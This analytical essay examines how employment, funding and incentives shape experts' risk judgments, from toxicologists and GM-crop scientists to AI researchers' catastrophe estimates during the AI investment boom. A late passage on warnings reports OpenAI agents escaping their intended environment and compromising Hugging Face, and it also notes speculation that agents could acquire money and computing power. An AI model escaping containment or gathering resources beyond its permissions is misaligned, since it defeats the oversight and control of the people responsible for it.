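Toxicologists can rarely test suspected carcinogens on people, so they give large doses to rats and mice and judge whether the results would hold for humans. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, asked 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology how far they trusted such tests. (Neil published the full version in 1992 under the name Kraus.) *Intuitive Toxicology II*, by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, put similar questions to 150 Canadian toxicologists in 1993. The same team surveyed 312 British toxicologists in 1994 for *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996).

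| Share who agreed | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals' reactions reliably predict humans' (Canada) | 68.2% | 71.7% | 68.4% |
| Animals' reactions reliably predict humans' (Britain) | 51.7% | 36.9% | 50.0% |
| A chemical that causes cancer in animals will cause it in humans (United States) | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| A chemical that causes cancer in animals will cause it in humans (Canada) | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
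| A chemical that causes cancer in animals will cause it in humans (Britain) | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

Industry toxicologists trusted animal tests about as much as academics did, or more, except when a test found cancer. The Canadian and British gaps on the cancer question are small enough that either could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain a gap in the same direction in three countries.

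This looks like motivated belief, which would lead people to doubt only unwelcome results, but there is also a scientific reason to doubt positive results. Some chemicals cause tumours only at the very high doses used in laboratories, and 85.5% of the British toxicologists agreed that animal cancer studies overestimate human risks for this reason. Toxicologists in industry had more experience of testing, so they may have seen more of these false alarms. Slovic and colleagues warn that they could not separate the effect of employer from that of experience.

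The British survey also asked about 29 hazards, and academics generally rated them riskier than industry toxicologists did. The hazards with the largest gaps included workplace chemicals and prescription drugs, but also suntanning and alcohol, which a chemical or drug company has little reason to defend, so the industry toxicologists may just have been less anxious people.

Gender explains part of the difference. Women rated almost every hazard higher than men did, and they made up 38% of the academics but only 23% of the industry toxicologists. But gender can't explain the largest gaps, which were over 15 percentage points. Even if women had been 30 points more likely than men to call a hazard moderate or high, the different shares of women would have produced a gap of less than 5 points.

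### Nuclear waste, GM crops and nanotechnology

In *Politics and scientific expertise* (1993), Barke and Jenkins-Smith compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers. Those at universities or in state and local governments thought nuclear energy and its waste were riskier than did business consultants and scientists in private laboratories or federal organisations. This was true whatever their field. Life scientists were also more worried than physicists, chemists and engineers.

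These appear to be the same scientists that Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues surveyed in Colorado and New Mexico for *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*. Both states had large federal facilities that produced or used nuclear materials. Government employers, like companies, can therefore have a stake in how dangerous their scientists think something is.

Kvakkestad, Gillund and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Deliberate Release of GM Crops*, interviewed 62 Scandinavian scientists and asked them to rank 36 statements by how much they agreed. Two views emerged, with cautious scientists stressing that the crops' effects on the environment were unpredictable and favourable ones stressing that the crops were useful and posed no unique risks. The table covers the 56 scientists who clearly held one view or the other.

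| | Cautious | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
| All scientists with only public funding | 30 | 9 |
| All scientists with some or all funding from the GM industry | 1 | 16 |
| Molecular biologists at universities, only public funding | 3 | 7 |
| Molecular biologists at universities, some or all funding from the GM industry | 1 | 5 |

The scientists' fields account for some of the close match between funding and opinion in the first two rows, because all 13 ecologists had public funding and took the cautious view. Kvakkestad and colleagues found that funding still mattered among the 30 molecular biologists alone. But ten of those worked for GM companies and were all favourable, while four did risk research at an independent foundation and were all cautious. Among molecular biologists at universities, who had the most similar jobs, five of the six with industry money were favourable, compared with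 seven of the ten without it, a difference that means very little with so few people.

The foundation existed to keep research independent of industry and university priorities. All six of its scientists still took the cautious view, so independence from industry funding evidently doesn't guarantee a range of opinions.

Experts' views of risk can differ by role even when few of them work for companies. *Scientists versus Regulators* (Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 404 American and Canadian experts on nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials. Of the scientists who developed these materials, 61% thought the benefits would greatly outweigh the risks, compared with 44% of the scientists who studied their safety and 28% of regulators. About four in five of the developers were academics, so company salaries can't explain much of the difference. Training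 might, since most of the developers were physical scientists and most of the safety researchers came from biology, health or environmental science.

However, people who work on a technology sometimes worry about it more than outsiders do. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists* describes a survey in which scientists worried more than the public about nanotechnology's unknown effects. According to The Rose Sheet's *Nanotech worries scientists*, 20% of the 363 leading nanotechnology scientists and engineers in that survey thought new forms of pollution might emerge, compared with 15% of the public.

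### Choosing an employer that suits one's views

Someone who thinks GM crops are reckless is unlikely to apply for a job at a company that makes them, and the company is unlikely to offer one. Selection like this could produce all of the gaps in views between employees of different organisations, even if no employer had changed anyone's mind. Kvakkestad and colleagues accept that their results could reflect recruitment, the influence of the workplace, or both. Randomised experiments have shown that being assigned a role can bias people's sincere beliefs, but they haven't shown how much of these gaps that bias explains.

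Experts who worry about a technology's risks may also be self-selected. Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, propose that some elite groups' growing concern about new technologies was partly a substitute for ideological criticism of American society. If so, scientists outside the industry are not a neutral benchmark. However, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that political ideology was an important predictor of legislators' perceptions of nuclear waste risks, but not of scientists' perceptions.

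Each of these surveys also compared different people at a single time, so they can't show whether toxicologists became less worried after moving into industry, or whether plant scientists did as seed companies invested more. The gap on animal tests was widest in the earliest survey, but that was also the only American one, so the difference isn't evidence of a trend. Only repeated surveys of the same scientists, including those who left the field, could show how a boom affects their judgments.

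Whatever the cause, a larger share of industry scientists on a government advisory panel will probably lower the panel's average estimate of risk. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, because banning industry payments to panel members would do little to change opinions they had held since graduate school.

### How large benefits can make risks seem small

Experts may also become less worried about a technology without any influence from an employer. The affect heuristic is a tendency to judge the risks and benefits of something by how one feels about it. People who like a technology tend to think its benefits are large and its risks small, and people who dislike it tend to think the opposite. But large risks and large benefits often go together, because people have little reason to keep using something dangerous if it isn't useful.

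Suppose a new pesticide raises harvests by 30% when everyone expected 10%. This is a good reason to tolerate more risk from the pesticide, but it isn't evidence about whether the pesticide causes cancer. Someone relying on the affect heuristic would still think cancer had become less likely. Under diagnostic expectations, people overreact to news that does bear on the outcome. The affect heuristic, unlike diagnostic expectations, therefore gives a reason to expect that a boom full of good news about a technology's usefulness will make people calmer about its physical dangers.

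*Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that emotion influences scientists' judgments of risk, as it does the public's. The Canadian toxicologists' ratings of 38 hazards offer some support. Those who agreed that chemicals had improved health more than they had harmed it tended to rate the risks lower (a correlation of −0.34). But that statement was partly about harm, so some of the correlation was inevitable.

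The toxicologists' ratings of unrelated hazards also tended to rise and fall together. Those who were more worried about nuclear power tended to be more worried about street drugs, with a correlation of 0.32. This suggests that some people worry more than others about hazards in general, which is different from having a good or bad feeling about a particular technology.

The GM scientists' views only partly fit the affect heuristic. The favourable group saw large benefits and small risks, but the cautious group was mostly neutral about the benefits. Kvakkestad and colleagues noticed that the two groups felt strongly about different questions and seldom contradicted each other directly. A panel's conclusion could therefore depend on whether its chair asked first about food supplies or about unforeseen effects on ecosystems.

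### Certainty one step away from the research

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie's "certainty trough" is a dip in uncertainty among people one step away from the research on a technology. These people are committed to the technology and rely on knowledge about it that they did not produce. Those who produce the knowledge tend to be more uncertain because they see the technology's weaknesses at first hand, and outsiders who distrust the whole enterprise also tend to be more uncertain. A boom could put more people in the trough by attracting investors, managers and officials who depend on a technology they did not develop.

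In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found that AI researchers in firms were more likely than those in universities to think the public worries too much about AI.

Toxicologists' doubts about their own methods fit the first part of MacKenzie's idea. In Canada, 82% of the public but only 51% of toxicologists thought that a chemical that caused cancer in animals would cause it in humans. But the public is hardly committed to animal testing, so this comparison does not fully test the idea.

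When Beaudrie and colleagues surveyed experts on whether the benefits of nanotechnology outweigh its risks, 11% of developers answered "don't know", compared with 16% of safety scientists and 23% of regulators. This fits MacKenzie's prediction that people who are committed to a technology but one step away from producing the knowledge about it are more certain than those who produce it. The result would contradict him if developers counted as the closest group, but the question was partly about toxicity, and safety scientists produce most of the knowledge about that.

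An idea is hard to refute if researchers can decide afterwards who counts as close to the research. Still, the second interpretation seems more sensible. Someone who knows how to make a material doesn't necessarily know what it does in a lung, and governments should be careful about treating these two kinds of knowledge as the same.

### Sponsors and published conclusions

Regulators often rely on published research instead of asking scientists directly, and the conclusions of that research also vary with who funds it. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking, published between 1980 and 1995. They found that authors with tobacco industry links were "88 times more likely" than other authors to conclude that passive smoking was not harmful, according to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*.

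The figure of 88 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If 10% of reviews by unaffiliated authors had found no harm, the odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying by 88 gives odds of nearly 10 to 1 for affiliated authors, or a probability of about 91%. The difference is still enormous, and better data can't easily explain it, because reviewers can all read the same published studies. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded them, so readers often had no way to take the funding into account.

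Tobacco is an extreme case, because the industry set out to create doubt. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking women married to heavy smokers had up to twice the lung cancer risk of those married to non-smokers. In *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study*, Hong and Bero document the industry's attempts to refute this finding by producing a credible alternative study. According to a chapter published by the European Environment Agency, the industry also suppressed unfavourable research and tried to change the standards by which scientists judged evidence.

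Medicine is a better guide to ordinary sponsorship. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies with other sponsors. The company-sponsored studies more often found that the product worked. Posts collected by Altmetric, a service that tracks online mentions of research, quote a risk ratio of 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if half of the other studies had favoured the product, about 64% of the company-sponsored studies would have too.

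The conclusions of industry-sponsored studies agreed with the studies' own results less often, at 0.83 times the rate of other studies, though this finding rests on only six papers. Companies might get better results because they pay to test the products most likely to work, but that would not explain the lower agreement. The Cochrane Primary Care Group's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* reports that the reviewers could not combine the 19 papers on the size of the benefits, so the review shows that favourable results were more common, but not how much sponsorship inflated them.

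The review is also only indirect evidence about hazards. TranspariMED (2017), which campaigns for transparency in medical research, summarised it as showing that company studies find fewer harms as well as greater benefits. In their own conclusions, however, Lundh and colleagues mention only efficacy results and the studies' overall conclusions.

### How honest data can still mislead

A sponsor can influence what the evidence appears to show without anyone falsifying data. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several ways, including question framing, study design and selective reporting of favourable results.

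A company worried that its product might cause cancer could pay for research on skin irritation instead, or end a study after two years when tumours would take twenty to appear. It could also compare its new drug with an unusually high dose of a rival drug, which would make the new drug's side effects look mild. The researchers could report all of these results accurately.

A study can also miss a hazard because it is too small. Suppose a product seriously harms one user in 1,000. A company that follows 3,000 users has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If it follows only 300, the chance falls to 26%, so about three times out of four it can truthfully report that it found no serious harm.

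If the company runs four of these small studies, there is a 70% chance that at least one will find a case, but a more than 99% chance that at least one will find none. If the company publishes only the studies that found none, all the results readers see will be reassuring. Rating shopping by bond issuers had much the same effect.

Checking each published study for errors may not reveal the problem. Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard assessments of bias could not explain the advantage of company-sponsored studies. Those assessments check, for example, whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, which researchers can do properly while addressing the wrong question. Journals commonly require authors to disclose the sponsor's role in designing and publishing a study, but TranspariMED reports that journals often fail to enforce this requirement.

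Selective funding and publication also affect experts who take no money from industry. A university toxicologist who reads the published studies carefully and without bias will still underestimate the danger if the worrying studies are missing. Comparing this toxicologist with one in industry would not reveal the error, because both have read the same incomplete evidence. A boom could make the problem worse if companies pay for most of the research on a technology. Excluding their employees from advisory panels would not solve it. Governments or charities would need to pay for the studies that companies have little reason to run, and make sure researchers publish the results whatever they find.

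## AI researchers' risk estimates during the investment boom

Surveys don't clearly show that AI researchers became less worried about risk as investment in their field grew, even though toxicologists and plant scientists who worked for industry tended to worry less about hazards than academics did. AI researchers' typical estimate of the chance of a catastrophe hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, and in 2026 some of the most alarming public warnings came from people who worked for the leading AI companies or had just left them.

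### A steady median while spending soared

According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), AI investment has grown faster than Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The computing power used to train the leading models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024. Even at the slower rate, it grew about 16,000-fold between 2016 and 2023. Companies have also borrowed heavily to pay for AI.

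The longest record of what AI researchers expect comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences, and got 352 responses in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared the three surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025).

Two of the questions are about catastrophe. In one, researchers assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the other, newer question, they estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

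| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcome, mean | – | 14% | 9% |
| Researchers giving an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Extremely good outcome, median | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Extinction or similar, median | not asked | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or similar, mean | not asked | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Even chance that machines can do every task better by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
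| Researchers wanting more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The median in the first row stayed at 5% over seven years of growth, but that doesn't show that researchers' views stayed the same. Many people answer in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% while many individual answers change. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell by ten percentage points and the mean fell by more than a third, but the median did not change.

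That fall came as the boom took off, since OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. But researchers weren't simply becoming more optimistic, because their answers shifted slightly away from both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The mean answer to the extinction question didn't fall.

The difference between the two questions may be informative. The extinction question does not tell researchers to assume that very capable machines will exist, so the answer depends on two judgments:

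chance of catastrophe = chance that AI becomes powerful enough × chance of catastrophe if it does

A boom could raise researchers' estimates of how powerful AI will become while lowering their estimates of how likely powerful AI is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking that AI has a 40% chance of becoming powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 20% chance of causing one if it does. The overall risk is 8%. After a few years of rapid progress during a boom, the researcher changes the first figure to 80% and the second to 10%. The overall risk is still 8%, even though the researcher is now much more confident that AI will become powerful and that people can control it.

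Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI researchers brought forward their estimated date for very capable machines by 13 years. Their average risk estimate fell when they were told to assume such machines and stayed about the same when they were not. But only 149 people answered the extinction question in 2022, so that year's mean is imprecise. The 2023 answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. On average, researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 16.2% without the assumption, but the chance of extremely bad outcomes at only 9% with it. The second question asked them to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may lead people to give each outcome less than they would if asked about it alone.

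Estimates can easily differ more between wordings of a question than between survey years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the forecast date for human-level AI shifts by more than 69 years depending on whether the question is about tasks or whole occupations. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked the question. A trend is therefore worth discussing only if the wording has stayed the same, as it mostly has in these surveys.

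The respondents changed between surveys, however, because each survey went to recent authors and newcomers were entering the field. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the risk estimates. They also found that, in 2023, authors from the two conferences surveyed in 2022 gave similar answers to authors from the four venues added that year. They mention a 2019 survey in which a different team approached authors from the same two conferences and got a median of only 2% for extremely bad outcomes. Opinion may have dipped and recovered, or the two teams may have attracted different people.

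AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the results of the 2024 survey in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". This suggests that the expected dates moved closer again and that researchers are still worried.

### The same forecasters nine months apart

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids the problem of changing membership by surveying the same people again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) gave in mid-2025 with those they gave in April and May 2026.

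Panelists estimated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individuals (74%) stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

Superforecasters are a rough comparison group because they presumably have less at stake in AI than people who work on it. Their average rose by 0.19 more than the experts' did, so a professional stake in AI does not seem to have driven the increase. But the superforecasters started lower and may have been catching up, some of them may own AI shares, and some of the experts may have no financial stake.

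Hype doesn't seem to have inflated the experts' forecasts of short-term progress either. They predicted that by the end of 2026, the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. An Anthropic model called Mythos had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

None of this measures risk directly, because a technology could score 9 by curing most diseases or by killing most people. The panel first forecast AI catastrophes in the following wave, in May and June 2026, so there is no earlier answer to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians for 2100, for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, belong to a longer set of forecasts:

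| Catastrophe caused by AI by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures give some idea of how much an unbiased expert's estimate should rise in a boom. Suppose an expert accepts the bottom row and gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance. The expert's estimate of the overall risk by 2100 is then 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. If new investment raises the chance of rapid progress to 50%, the estimate should rise to 6%, even though the expert has learned nothing new about how dangerous AI is. An expert who still said 4% would need some reason to think AI had become safer.

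Experts who underestimate progress will therefore also underestimate risk. This makes the flat median in the AI Impacts surveys a little suspicious, although researchers may have had good reasons for it, such as better safety techniques or more attention from governments.

The panel's estimates also fit poorly with a general rule that people with a larger stake in AI worry less about it. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%, which fits the rule, but the general public, who mostly have the least to gain from AI companies, gave only 35%.

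### Company researchers and academics

The Institute's summaries treat the experts as a single group, so they can't show whether people at AI companies answered differently from academics. Grace's *FAQ*, a defence of the AI Impacts survey's methods, reports that in 2023 the median estimate of the risk of extinction or something similar was at least 5% among both industry and academic researchers. That rules out a big difference in one direction, but not a small one. The industry group in such a sample is also broad, since it would include a researcher at a supermarket chain as well as one at OpenAI.

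O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London got a very different headline result when they surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries. According to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, they asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and only 3% of respondents named existential risk. Here too, the figure was no different in industry than in academia.

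The UCL survey doesn't support the rest of the Centre's title, which says the survey suggests that researchers are not concerned. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. If every researcher felt that way, nobody in the UCL survey would name existential risk, but the median in the AI Impacts survey would still be 5%. In that survey, 86% of researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other scenario.

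In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 54% of researchers said one classic account of how advanced AI could go wrong, that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", describes at least a very important problem. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

The UCL survey did find differences between employers on issues other than catastrophic risk, including whether the public worries too much and how companies may use training data. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 25% of respondents in industry thought companies should be free to train AI on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics agreed with the public and were even more likely to say that companies should need creators' explicit permission. A permission rule would cost AI companies a lot of money, so self-interest may explain the difference between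 industry and the public, though it is only five percentage points.

Company researchers can be more worried than academics about the more speculative dangers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical that automation would lead to explosive growth in what AI can do than the researchers at frontier companies (those building the most advanced models).

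This helps to explain why AI does not follow the pattern of chemicals and GM crops. An AI company is worth more when its future products seem more powerful, whereas a chemical company gains nothing if people believe its product is extraordinarily potent in unexpected ways. Anyone who believes AI will be that powerful already accepts at least one of the two conditions for a catastrophe, so enthusiasm and alarm can grow together. Company researchers may also know more, because they see new models before anyone else. The interviewers selected the 25 people in the sample, which is too small to show whether knowledge, self-interest or recruitment accounts for the difference.

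Much of the advice that reaches policymakers comes from groups with very few employees of frontier AI companies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, nine of the 227 panelists who gave their type of employer worked for a frontier AI company, while 102 worked for universities. Almost all of the experts had spent at least two years working on AI risk. A panel like this is well protected from commercial pressure, but it consists mostly of people who considered AI risk important enough to work on.

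Selecting people by their interest in a danger can greatly affect their average risk estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard a close variant of the AI Impacts extinction question. Before the event, their average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. Few of the changes attributed to the boom are nearly as large as that difference, although the Harvard question assumed that AI development would continue unimpeded and was asked more than two years later.

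### Shares, resignations and silence

Many employees of AI companies own shares in them, and the boom has made some of those shares extremely valuable. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Such wealth gives people a strong motive to believe that their company is doing good. The experiments on conflicts of interest suggest that working for one side can distort sincere beliefs even without a share in the profits.

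Owning shares is less clearly a reason to stay silent. Suppose an employee with $2 million in shares publicly calls for strict regulation that would cut the company's value by a tenth. The employee would lose $200,000 if the regulation passed, but if speaking out raises the chance of that by one in a thousand, the expected loss from speaking out is only $200. The employee has a much stronger reason to stay silent if the company can take the shares away.

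In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to agree never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company removed the terms and released most former employees from them.

A threat like this can work without anyone carrying it out. It would have discouraged former employees from saying what they believed, so their public statements before mid-2024 are poor evidence that they were unworried. It should have had much less effect on anonymous surveys such as AI Impacts'. Those surveys found no sudden jump in concern among researchers generally between 2022 and 2023, but most of the researchers surveyed had never worked for OpenAI.

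Share sales can also make people more candid. Someone who has turned shares into cash has less to lose if the company's value falls, and can afford to resign. A boom might therefore keep employees quiet until they can sell their shares, then leave them freer to speak.

Researchers also keep quiet about AI risk for reasons other than money. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which many prominent researchers signed in 2023, describes concerns about AI's most severe risks as difficult to voice and offers a single short sentence as a way around this. That makes sense if researchers are afraid of looking foolish alone, as in models of reputational herding, because a joint statement lets them all take that risk at once.

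None of these surveys follows researchers as they move from universities into companies. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could do so most easily because it regularly surveys the same identifiable people.

### Are the warnings marketing?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress until people could no longer understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing it down. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

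In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned after three years of training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) gathered warnings from nine AI experts within two days. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, a safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans in the next ten years above 10%. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high".

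Sceptics have long suspected that such warnings are a form of advertising. A company that says its product might end civilisation also implies that it is extremely powerful, which could impress investors. The company might also hope for regulations that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Sceptics can make a similar charge about countries, since a pause would suit whoever is ahead. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that several AI chief executives suddenly began calling for a slowdown after Coxon's resignation, and that China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War tactic".

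Coxon anticipated the accusation, writing "This is not a marketing stunt", and claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press while expressing fear in private. If so, their public statements understate what they believe, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings were marketing. This is one former employee's account of private conversations, so it deserves some caution. But Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic in the middle of a boom, which makes a marketing motive less likely.

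The survey record is also evidence against the marketing theory. In 2016, years before there were chatbots to sell, researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 5%. Academics, who had no product to advertise, gave similar answers to researchers in industry. Marketing might explain why chief executives talk about extinction in interviews, but it can't explain why thousands of researchers gave such high figures in anonymous surveys.

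The employees' request is harder to interpret. Companies don't usually ask governments to help slow their own industry. The signatories said each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, so an employee could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still keep working there. However, asking for tools that would make a slowdown possible has little effect on a company until somebody uses them. The 1,171 signatures also don't measure how many colleagues read the statement and disagreed.

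Researchers also had real news to react to. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that agents might earn their own money and buy their own computing power, and that a loss of control was entirely possible if nobody acted. The Trump administration was unmoved and argued that America couldn't pause because China would continue development.

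An incident like that should make an unbiased expert more worried, though some of the alarm, even if sincere, may be an overreaction to the news.

Coxon's post probably also made it easier for people to voice their warnings in September. AI did not become much more dangerous in the two days after Coxon resigned, so most of the people who spoke up then must have held their views already. Some people were changing their minds too. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon.

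Reputational herding would produce much the same burst of warnings. Once most of the colleagues a researcher respects have signed a statement, refusing to sign takes more courage than signing. In *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, Kohout (2026) traces the industry's contradictions to ideologies that pervade the tech world. A thousand employees who share an ideology could all be completely sincere, but their agreement would be weaker evidence of the risk.

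Other researchers may also have grown more cautious. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a new survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% chose faster progress. The two questions are too different to establish a trend, but the difference between the results is in the direction one would expect from the year's events.

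### Do the warnings follow safety funding?

Philanthropists, like companies, fund experts. They have paid for a lot of research on catastrophic risks from AI, so some people's careers now depend on those risks being worth studying. Two such funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid for the AI Impacts surveys.

Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little incentive to please anyone in particular. Much of the money also goes to the respondents, who each received $50 in 2023 to raise the response rate and so reduce bias. Grace argues that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it.

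The first reply is not very reassuring, since funding may have been easy to find because safety funders like the surveys' results. The choice of question also matters, as it does in medical research. A funder more interested in copyright than in extinction would have commissioned a different survey and got different headlines, as the UCL team's results illustrate.

The data are better evidence against selection bias. If worried people had been especially keen to take part, respondents who had hardly thought about the subject should have given lower estimates. Grace found that those who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as everyone else's. Only about 10% of respondents described the subject as a particular interest, so there can't have been enough committed safety researchers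 to determine the median.

Invitations did not mention risk, and about 95% of people who started the survey finished it. Grace also calculated that the median would still have been 5% if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction questions had been among the least worried.

People who never opened the survey are more of a problem. Only 15% of those invited took part. On the main extinction question, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If every non-respondent would have given a lower one, the share among everyone invited would be only 7%. That is very unlikely, given how little the invitation revealed, but the 47% figure still depends heavily on non-respondents being roughly similar to respondents. Grace notes that the UCL survey had an even lower response rate, 4%, and apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. She is comparing a rival's survey with her own,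 but critics of either survey should hold the one they prefer to the same standard.

The broader suspicion about safety funding applies to specialists in catastrophic risk. Grace and colleagues describe a 2022 forecasting tournament in which participants estimated the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100.

| | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General experts on existential risk | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |
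| AI experts | 3% | 0.5–10% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1–4% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.1–0.75% |

The order is what one would expect if people exaggerated the dangers they were paid to study, if people who were already worried chose to study those dangers, or if the specialists understood something the others didn't. There were only 15 general experts on existential risk, and the three expert groups' intervals overlap a good deal.

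This is the toxicologists' problem in reverse. Anyone who discounts reassurance from industry scientists because of who pays them should also discount alarm from philanthropically funded scientists, at least until there is better evidence on whether funding changes scientists' views or scientists choose jobs that fit the views they already hold. The AI Impacts respondents are useful because most of them belong to neither group.

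### Analysts' forecasts for AI shares

Stock analysts, who judge investment risk, were overestimating large companies' earnings growth long before the AI boom. These errors compound. Over five years, the 13% annual growth that analysts have typically predicted would raise a company's profits by 84%, while the actual 7% would raise them by only 40%. An investor who paid a price based on the first figure and got the second could lose a lot of money even though the company had prospered. If analysts are as overoptimistic about AI companies as they have been about large companies in general, their forecasts understate the investment risk, even without added optimism from the boom.

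This risk may move in the opposite direction from the hazards that AI researchers worry about. The expert panel's median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is only a fifth as high if AI progress is slow as if it is rapid. But slow progress would hurt companies that have borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars in the hope of faster progress. An analyst and a safety researcher could therefore both be right if the analyst raised their assessment of AI's risk in the same month that the researcher lowered theirs.

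## Eliciting AI safety judgments during rapid investment growth

Elicitation means using structured procedures to get probabilities or other judgments from experts. The right procedure depends on what is distorting their answers. For example, paying experts for accuracy won't bring back pessimists who have left the field.

### Getting people to say what they think

Anonymity is the obvious remedy when experts believe one thing and say another, but it is hard to provide. If only four people at a company test its models for dangerous abilities, their manager can infer a good deal about who said what from a table of their answers. Organisers can reduce this problem by recording jobs and wealth in broad categories and publishing nothing about very small groups.

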